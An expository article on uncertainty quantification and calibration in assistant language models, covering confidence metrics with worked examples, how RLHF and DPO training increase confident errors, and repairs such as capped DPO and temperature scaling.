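# Uncertainty quantification for assistant language models and how it relates to explaining their outputs

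## What confidence, calibration and explanation mean here

Uncertainty quantification for a language model means estimating how much trust each of its outputs deserves. A language model is a program that continues text. An assistant model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer users. Assistants often state wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader can learn little from the prose about whether an answer is correct. Asking the assistant how sure it is isn't a reliable check either. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that misstates the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and, when the user asks, replies that it is "100% confident".

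Research on uncertainty overlaps with research on explanation in several ways. A user who sees a low confidence score next to an answer will want to know why the score is low, and explanations themselves vary in reliability.

### From predicted text to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Since every step depends on all the tokens before it, the probability of a whole answer is a product, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write as

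$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where *x* is the question and *y* an answer of *T* tokens.

This product is the probability of a string of words, not the probability that the answer is true, though many confidence scores start from it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained model as a probability distribution over texts that approximates the distribution of its training texts. A false sentence that many people write can therefore get a higher probability than a true one that few people write.

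Length also distorts the product. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, even if the extra ten only add politeness. Wording distorts it as well, because "10 cents" and the same amount written with a dollar sign are different strings, so the probability of that answer is split between them. Researchers can correct for length by averaging over tokens, and for wording by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Neither correction helps when the model is consistently wrong, as in a mathematics question from Liang and colleagues on which a small model's sampled answers all agree and are all wrong.

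A base model, which has learned only to predict text, makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a three-step remedy. Developers first fine-tune the base model on example answers. They then collect people's preferences between alternative outputs and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, the base model, with 175 billion.

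Training a good reward model is hard, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and a bad one spoils the step that follows. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the need for it. The method, DPO for short, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, with no reinforcement learning. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, it minimises

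$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the frozen copy and the rejected answer loses it. Training favors true answers only to the extent that the people who compared the answers preferred them. Developers now also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. After any of these stages, the token probabilities no longer reflect only the frequencies of text, and alignment training tends to harm their calibration.

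### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in what is being predicted, so no amount of training removes it. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate the epistemic kind with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, which gave 6 as the seventh decimal of the square root of 2. The digit is 5, and a better-trained model would get it right, although the example is not entirely clear-cut because the number does end in 6 when rounded to seven places. Tomorrow's temperature is an example of aleatoric uncertainty because it stays uncertain for any model.

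With assistants, much of the aleatoric uncertainty comes from the user's question. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which even a perfectly informed model cannot answer without knowing the sport. An ambiguous question calls for asking the user to clarify, whereas missing knowledge calls for a hedge, a search or a better model.

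Some questions fit neither description. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of being asked to name an animal that lives in the desert. The request is clear and the model may have all the knowledge it needs, but the probability is spread over camels, scorpions and other suitable animals. Each answer therefore has a low probability, and repeated samples disagree, although any of them would be acceptable. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) divides uncertainty differently, separating ambiguous input and gaps in knowledge from the randomness of picking tokens.

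*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) goes further and argues that the two-way division breaks down for chatbots, partly because the standard definitions contradict each other. For example, a learner might have narrowed its hypotheses about a coin to two, that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many hypotheses remain.

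Conversation also affects which uncertainty counts as irreducible. The question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. This ambiguity can't be reduced from the text alone, but it disappears once the user names a country. Whether to call it aleatoric therefore depends on whether the assistant will ask. Kirchhof and colleagues adopt the view, from older engineering literature, that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" serve only to show others which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

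Estimates of the two kinds are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments, on image classifiers rather than language models, in which the supposedly separate estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. Nahum and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models. Several methods estimate ambiguity by having the model answer each possible reading of a question and comparing the answers, so an ambiguous question looks clear if the model defaults to the same guess for every reading.

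A question that needs clarifying still differs in practice from a fact that needs looking up. But a paper's "epistemic" score may include a good deal of ambiguity, and its "aleatoric" score may include a good deal of missing knowledge.

### Measuring confidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, distinguish uncertainty from confidence, though papers often treat them as two ends of one scale. Uncertainty describes the spread of a model's possible answers to a question, while confidence applies to one particular answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to Lyon and 20% each to Lille, Nice and Nantes. The spread, measured as entropy, is 1.92 bits whichever city the model outputs, but the confidence is 0.4 if it outputs Lyon and 0.2 if it outputs Nice.

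A confidence score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *c*, a share *c* of the answers with confidence *c* is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. One sorts the *N* answers into *B* bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers *n*_b in the bin:

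$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Zero is perfect. The value depends somewhat on the choice of bins, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out. The Brier score needs no bins. With confidence *c*ᵢ and outcome *o*ᵢ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), it is

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2,$$

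and lower is better.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It compares every right answer *i* with every wrong answer *j* and counts a tie as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr).$$

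The bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For example, a model might give 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.10. For the Brier score, the answers at 90% contribute 70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9² = 25, and those at 60% contribute 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6² = 24. Dividing the total of 49 by 200 answers gives 0.245. For the AUROC, the 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones form 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 70 × 40 = 2,800 pairs, and 70 × 30 + 60 × 40 = 4,500 pairs are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or about 0.555.

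Replacing all of these numbers with 65%, the model's overall accuracy, reduces the ECE to zero and improves the Brier score, but it makes the confidence scores useless for deciding which answers to check. A better fix is to lower the 90% to 70% and leave the 60% unchanged.

| Confidence on the two groups of answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
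| 65% on everything | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

The repair removes the miscalibration, which lowers the Brier score by 0.02, but it doesn't change the AUROC because the order of the answers stays the same. The model's two groups differ by only ten points in accuracy, and relabelling them cannot widen that gap. Calibration and separation are different properties, so a paper that reports only one omits information users need.

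All these measures depend on first deciding which answers are right. Liu and colleagues list human annotation, overlap in wording with a reference answer, and grading by a second language model as common methods, and warn that the choice can change an experiment's conclusions. Liang and colleagues add that papers often don't state their criterion and then compare results obtained under different criteria. Small differences in ECE or AUROC between papers therefore deserve little weight.

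### Two senses of explanation

"Explanation" can mean a faithful account of what in fact produced an output. It can also mean information that helps a person judge the output, whether or not it describes the machinery. The clearest official statement of the difference comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what an explainable system should provide:

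- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation Accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system arrived at the output.
- Knowledge Limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

An explanation can satisfy the Meaningful principle but fail Explanation Accuracy. A bird classifier might justify the label "cardinal" by showing similar cardinals from its training images. These help a birdwatcher check the label but may not show how the network computed it. Shilpika and colleagues note the same distinction in language research between plausibility, which is agreement with the reasons people would give, and faithfulness, which is how far the stated reasons actually support the model's prediction. Phillips and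 colleagues also separate both from the accuracy of the decision, because an explanation can correctly describe how a system reached a wrong label.

Phillips and colleagues discuss confidence under Knowledge Limits. They describe two ways a system can reach those limits, again using the bird classifier. A user may submit a picture of an apple, which is outside the system's domain, or a picture of a bird too blurred to identify, so that the confidence of the system's best guess falls below an internal threshold. In both cases the system should decline to name a species.

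This scheme suits an assistant less well than a bird classifier. Users ask an assistant about almost anything, so its domain has no clear boundary and the scheme depends mostly on the threshold. A threshold works only as well as the score it is applied to. With a cut-off of 0.8, the model in the worked example answers 100 questions and declines the other 100. It gets 30 of those answers wrong, although its stated confidence implied only 10 errors. With the flat 65% confidence on every question, it would decline all 200.

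For the blurred bird, Phillips and colleagues suggest telling the user that the picture contains a bird but the image quality is too low to identify it. The user then knows to take a better photograph. A bare "confidence 0.4" would have justified the same refusal, but the user would not have known what to do about it.

The main objection to current confidence scores is that they show how uncertain a model is but not why. An assistant may report a confidence of 0.4 because it lacks a fact, because the question is vague, or because there are several good answers. The user should look up the fact in the first case and rephrase the question in the second, but has nothing to fix in the third.

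Goloburda and colleagues show that failing to identify the cause of uncertainty also makes the uncertainty score worse. They built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one without the context needed to answer it. GPT-5 rewrote the questions and people checked the rewrites. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models by discarding the most uncertain answers first and measuring how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. On their scale, 0 is equivalent to discarding answers at random and 1 to discarding them in a perfect order.

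The best method, which combines token probabilities with a comparison of sampled answers, reached 0.644 on the questions with a single right answer. It fell to 0.392 on the questions with several right answers, and to 0.427 when the researchers mixed unanswerable questions in with the single-answer ones. The result for the models' confidence stated in words fell from 0.611 to 0.262 on the questions with several right answers. All 16 scores did worse in every mixed setting. The newest of the five models was GPT-4.1, from 2025, so the size of these drops may not carry over to current systems.

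Theory also supports the pattern. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a proof that scores based on agreement between samples, or between several models, are guaranteed to track lack of knowledge only when the question has no ambiguity.

Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that an assistant should tell its user which possibilities remain open, why it is unsure between them and what would help to decide. Researchers have begun to build methods for this. Kirchhof and colleagues would still use a calibrated probability and a threshold when another program only has to accept or reject the output, because these are simpler than a paragraph of reasons. For human readers, they require that the possibilities listed reflect the model's actual internal state rather than repeat a stock list that accompanied similar questions in the training data.

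## The same models before and after alignment training

The best-known evidence that alignment training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They cover a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Each plot groups the answer options by the probability the model gave them, with that probability on the horizontal axis and the share of correct options on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal, and the base model's points were close to it. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after alignment training with PPO.

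Two plots of one model can't show which part of the training harmed its calibration, and developers have since published little that would help. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. They describe their review as an illustration, not a full survey. Newer before-and-after evidence therefore comes mostly from smaller models whose developers release both the base version and the assistant.

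### Confident errors in five pairs of models

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five such pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which asks about entities of varying fame, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Each model always picked its most probable next token. A program marked an answer correct if it matched any name that Wikidata lists for the right entity.

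Their confidence score is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. They sorted the answers into four groups by whether the confidence reached 0.95 and whether the answer was right. Confident errors matter most in practice because a system that accepts every answer above 0.95 and sends the rest to a person for review would let them through. For example, Qwen3-8B's assistant version named Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan, with a confidence of 0.987.

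The table shows each base model's figure followed by its assistant's. The third column follows from the published counts.

| Model | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
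| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

After alignment training, the number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, and ECE rose by a factor of up to 15.5. Part of the increase in confident errors is because assistants are confident more often in general. Llama-3.1-8B's confident right answers also rose, from 1,406 to 4,996. The third column accounts for this. At most 5% of answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more should be wrong, a standard that all five base models meet and none of the assistants does.

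Raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy only slightly. When Huang and colleagues discarded the least confident fifth of the Mistral-7B assistant's confident answers, accuracy on the rest rose from 74.6% to 77.7%. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. At a moderate sampling temperature, 68.4% of the errors recurred as the same wrong name, which is why methods that compare several samples, such as semantic entropy, also do badly on these models.

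Faulty marking doesn't explain the result, since two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493. The accuracy figures are more doubtful, because they conflict with a breakdown by benchmark in the same paper. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% in the main comparison, but in the breakdown it rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. No weighting of the benchmark figures could produce that fall, so the two sets of numbers must come from different set-ups. The counts of confident errors also differ, with Qwen3-8B's rising by a factor of 35.4 in the main comparison and 10.0 in the breakdown. In both, confident errors increase at least tenfold for every pair, but the multiple for any single model is unreliable.

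The doubt about accuracy also applies to ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so a ten-point fall in accuracy adds 0.10 even if mean confidence stays the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reported fall in accuracy could account for about two fifths of the rise in ECE.

### From base model to assistant, one stage at a time

Comparing only the first and last versions doesn't show when confidence rises. Tülu 3, an assistant the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama-3.1-8B, allows a closer look because its developers released a checkpoint after each training stage: fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Huang and colleagues put all 22,267 questions to each checkpoint. The last column gives the margin, the difference between the raw scores of the two leading candidates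 for the answer's first token.

| Checkpoint | Confident right answers | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 63 | 4% | 1.26 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 13.3% | 258 | 8% | 1.47 |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 12% | 1.78 |
| After checkable rewards | 24.6% | 852 | 13% | 2.02 |

Every stage adds confident errors, and DPO adds the most. The answers stay at about three tokens, so length has little effect on the comparison.

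Answer length does distort the counts in the other series tested, which runs from Mistral-7B through a fine-tuned version to Zephyr, a DPO-trained assistant. Confident errors fall from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning, then rise to 655 after DPO. The fall is misleading because the fine-tuned model answers in sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official", which have many alternatives, pull the mean probability below the 0.95 threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the fine-tuned model makes more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

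Huang and colleagues also base their argument on the first token, where entropy drops sharply in the Zephyr series. But Zephyr's answers are 30 or 40 tokens long, and long answers often open with a word like "The". A model's certainty about that word is little indication of its certainty about the fact, so the Tülu series is better evidence.

### Where in the network the wrong answer takes the lead

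A language model computes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Mistral-7B). Each layer passes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next, and the model normally computes its output scores only from the last hidden state. A technique called the logit lens applies the final output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which shows which token would score highest if the computation stopped there.

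Huang and colleagues used it on 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers from each of two assistants, and on the rarer confident errors of their base models. In Mistral-7B, the leading token's margin over the runner-up stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26, then passed 4.0 within three layers. A margin of 4 makes the leading token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. The final top token moved into first place and stayed there from layer 28.4 on average for the assistant's errors, and from layer 27.3 for its right answers. In the Qwen assistant, both averages were about layer 35.3 out of 36.

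Right and wrong answers both gain their lead late, and the timing is much the same in the base models. The researchers selected only answers that ended above 0.95, which guaranteed a large final margin. The experiment shows where confident answers form, but it doesn't show that alignment training damages the late layers in particular.

Other measurements in the paper suggest that differences appear earlier. At layer 16, halfway through Mistral-7B, the assistant's predictions are already much less spread out than the base model's. A simple classifier trained on the layer-16 hidden states also separates confident right answers from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The logit lens can miss such information because it decodes middle layers with an output step fitted to the last layer.

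When a model is confidently wrong, how high it ranks the correct answer depends on how well known the fact is. On PopQA, which covers obscure facts, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 among Mistral-7B's candidates, so the model mostly lacked the answer. On TriviaQA, where the facts are more familiar, the median rank was 6, so the correct answer was often only a few places below the model's choice.

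### Changed weights or chat format

An assistant differs from its base model in two ways. Training has changed its weights, the numbers the network computes with, and users normally reach it through a chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The format might itself make the model sound sure. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three assistants the same questions in the chat format and as bare text. They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts of confident errors support only a weaker claim.

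| Model | Base model | Assistant, bare text | Assistant, chat format | Part of the increase present without chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |

The conclusion depends on ratios. Even without the chat format, Llama's assistant makes six times as many confident errors as its base model, so the changed weights have a real effect. Adding the format raises the multiple to 35. Of the 619 confident errors that Llama gained, only 90 appear without the format. The changed weights alone account for half of the increase in Mistral and less than half in the other two models.

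Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran the same kind of test on MMLU and got a result much more favorable to the claim. They compared six pairs of base and assistant models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and measured confidence by the probabilities of the letters A to D. Averaged over the six pairs, ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the assistants without the chat format and 0.220 with it, so about 83% of the increase occurred without the chat format. That share ranged from 43% for the largest Llama to 99% for the smallest Qwen.

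Several differences between the studies could explain the gap, including the form of the answer. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so the chat format can do little to change its phrasing. In Huang and colleagues' test, the model writes a name freely, and the chat format can affect both the wording and the length.

The bare prompts differ too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the base model and the assistant the same text. Huang and colleagues describe their prompts as identical, but the base model's prompt included two solved examples and an instruction to reply with only the name, while the assistant's had neither. Without that guidance, the assistant may answer in a full sentence, which would lower the mean token probability and keep some errors under 0.95. If so, the test understates the effect of the weights, and the true shares are higher than 15% to 51%.

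The measures also respond to different parts of the confidence scale. A count of answers above 0.95 depends on the top end, where a small increase can move many answers past the threshold, while ECE averages over the whole range. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compute ECE over all four options of each question, most of which are wrong and have low probability, so their values aren't directly comparable to those of Huang and colleagues.

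In the MMLU study, accuracy rises from 68.1% to 71.8% with the changed weights and to 72.9% with the chat format, so worse performance on the task can't explain the loss of calibration there. In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, accuracy falls instead, which inflates the ECE.

Neither study tested a base model in the chat format, so it is unclear whether the format raises confidence by itself or only in a model trained to respond to it. If it does so only in a trained model, the changed weights are also responsible for the effect that the tables attribute to the format. In both studies, assistants are worse calibrated than their base models in every pair tested, even without the chat markers. Adding the format usually worsens calibration further, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues trace some of its effect to models' higher confidence in answers presented as their own.

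### Reward models that prefer high confidence

One proposed cause is the reward models used in RLHF. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether these models reward stated confidence regardless of response quality. They took pairs of better and worse responses from the RewardBench benchmark and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each response. In the clearest test, the two responses were identical except that one had a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when the response was the worse one of its original pair. A model trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model, had the same bias.

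During PPO, the language model produces an answer and a stated confidence, and the reward model scores the two together. The same answer scores higher with a confidence of "9" than with "3", so over many updates the language model learns to state high numbers whether or not it is right.

In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO had lower ECE than the fine-tuned model it started from in nine of twelve comparisons, which mostly contradicts their statement that it worsened calibration. They also trained a variant with the same biased reward model, in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. This variant is a better test of the mechanism, and its ECE was higher than that of ordinary PPO in nine of the twelve comparisons. On the science questions of SciQ, answered without written reasoning, ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.096 and AUROC fell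 from 0.65 to 0.50, so the stated scores no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers retrained the reward model to prefer low scores on the worse responses, ECE on SciQ dropped to 0.027.

This is good evidence about stated numbers, but it doesn't directly explain the results on GPT-4 or those of Huang and colleagues, which concern token probabilities. Annotators' preference for assertive prose could also affect token probabilities, but Leng and colleagues didn't test this, because they varied only the score attached to an answer and not its wording.

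### Preference collapse

Another explanation does apply to token probabilities. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to what they call preference collapse, and propose a repair. As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise it, a model optimised for human preference comes to ignore alternative answers that may be correct and concentrates its probability on the favoured one.

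The DPO loss from the previous section shows how a mild preference can turn into near-certainty. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is how much training has raised the log of the probability ratio between the preferred answer *y*₊ and the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy.

Suppose that many people compare the same two answers and a share *q* of them prefers *y*₊. The average loss is then

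$$-q \log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

and it is lowest where

$$\beta\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the frozen copy gave both answers the same probability, the trained model's odds between them become *q*/(1 − *q*) raised to the power 1/β. With *q* = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model then gives 98% of the two answers' combined probability to the one that 60% of people preferred. A larger β weakens the effect.

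The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real runs may not. The experiments above support the idea only indirectly. The jump in confident errors at Tülu 3's DPO stage fits it, as does the finding that on familiar questions the right answer often ranks just behind the confident wrong one. On obscure questions, the right answer ranks far lower, so training may have had no likely correct alternative to suppress.

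### A preference loss that never stops pushing

Preference data rarely contain many votes on the same two answers. Usually each pair appears with a single label, so *q* is effectively 1 and the best value of Δ is infinite. Huang and colleagues make this their explanation of confident errors. The derivative of the loss for one pair is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

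The logistic function is positive for every finite input, so the derivative is always negative. Widening the gap therefore lowers the loss, however far ahead the preferred answer already is.

The pressure reaches individual tokens through the softmax function. When token *v* has the raw score *z*ᵥ, the log-probability of the preferred token *y*₊,ₜ changes with that score by

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_{+,t})}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = y_{+,t}] - \pi_\theta(v).$$

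This is positive for the preferred token and negative for all others. Each update therefore tends to raise the preferred token's score and lower the others, which widens the margin and moves the preferred token's probability toward 1. Neither formula depends on whether the preferred answer is true. Training can reduce the loss by making the model more certain, even when the model has no information about the subject.

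The derivation is sound for the gap within a training pair, but extending it to confident errors on new questions needs evidence. Δ can also grow because the rejected answer loses probability, even if the preferred one gains none. The training push to increase Δ weakens quickly as Δ grows. It falls to about 4% of its initial strength at βΔ = 3.8, so a short run may end long before Δ becomes extreme.

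Huang and colleagues tested the explanation by capping the gap. Their version of DPO replaces βΔ in the loss with

$$\min\bigl(\beta\Delta,\; M_{\max}\bigr), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\ln |V|}\right).$$

*H*_ref is the entropy of the frozen copy's prediction for the first token, |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary, and *M*₀ and γ are constants set to 3.8 and 1. Once βΔ passes the ceiling, the loss no longer changes with it, so the pair stops contributing to the model's updates. The ceiling is lower when *H*_ref is higher.

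The Mistral-7B assistant was trained further on 3,000 preference pairs, with and without the ceiling, for up to ten passes through the data. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors.

| Passes | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Reduction | Accuracy, standard and capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% and 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% and 47.5% |
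| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% and 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% and 47.6% |

The 35.3% reduction comes from the eighth pass, when standard DPO had already badly overtrained the model. After one pass, the difference was 39 errors. The capped model also ends up close to where it started, with over a thousand more confident errors than the Mistral base model, so the cap prevented further harm without undoing the effects of earlier training. The capped model's calibration still worsened, with ECE rising from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 for standard DPO.

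Making the cap depend on entropy seems to add little. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, standard DPO produced 153 confident errors, a fixed cap 142, and nine entropy-dependent settings between 138 and 143. The reduction comes from the cap itself, which supports the view that growing gaps cause some confident errors. Capped DPO also helped with a different preference dataset, where one pass produced 5.3% fewer confident errors than standard DPO.

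Runaway margins don't easily explain Qwen3-8B's confident errors. The model's original alignment training had multiplied them by at least ten, yet standard DPO produced no runaway margins in it and the ceiling made almost no difference. The last stage of Tülu 3 is also hard to explain this way, because it added 231 confident errors using checkable rewards, without preference pairs or a DPO loss. Huang and colleagues suggest that right-or-wrong rewards widen margins in a similar way, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to scoring that gives a wrong guess the same zero as "I don't know", but the capped-DPO experiment tests neither idea.

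## Repairing a model's probabilities after alignment

Capping the preference loss slows the harm to calibration during training, but it doesn't repair an assistant that is already overconfident. That assistant's confidence scores need correcting afterwards, preferably without losing the accuracy and helpfulness that alignment training added. Some repairs adjust only the probabilities, while others train the model further.

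### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair divides all of the model's raw scores by one positive number, the temperature τ, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. For a question with *K* options and raw scores *z*₁ to *z*_K, the probability of option *i* becomes

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. With raw scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0, the leading option has a probability of 0.83 at τ = 1 and 0.58 at τ = 2.

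To choose τ, one collects *N* questions with known answers and minimises the average negative log-probability of the right answer *y*ₙ:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_{y_n}(\tau).$$

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and the raw score of its chosen answer is always 3 points higher than that of the alternative. Its confidence is then 95% every time, but only 80 answers are right. If the raw scores are divided by a temperature τ, the average log loss is −0.8 log σ(3/τ) − 0.2 log σ(−3/τ), where σ is the logistic function. The loss is lowest when σ(3/τ) = 0.8, which gives τ = 3/ln 4, or about 2.16, and a confidence of 80% on every answer.

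Temperature scaling doesn't require the model's weights. Log-probabilities for all the options are enough, because they differ from the raw scores only by a constant that cancels in the formula.

### What a temperature leaves unchanged

Dividing by a positive number keeps the options in the same order, so the assistant gives the same answers as before. In the example, 20 of the 100 answers are still wrong, and all 100 still share one confidence value, so a user can't tell which to check.

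Whether temperature scaling preserves the ranking of answers by confidence depends on the number of options. With a single yes-or-no score *z*, the confidence σ(*z*/τ) rises with *z* at every temperature τ, so the ranking and the AUROC never change. This applies to P(True), the probability a model gives to "yes" or "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

With three or more options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose that on question A the leading option is 0.8 points ahead of one rival and 10 points ahead of two others, while on question B it is 2 points ahead of all three rivals. At τ = 1, the confidence is 0.69 on A and 0.71 on B. At τ = 2, it is 0.59 on A and 0.48 on B, because a higher temperature lowers confidence more when the answer has several plausible rivals. AUROC can rise or fall as a result, but two questions with identical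 scores always have identical confidence.

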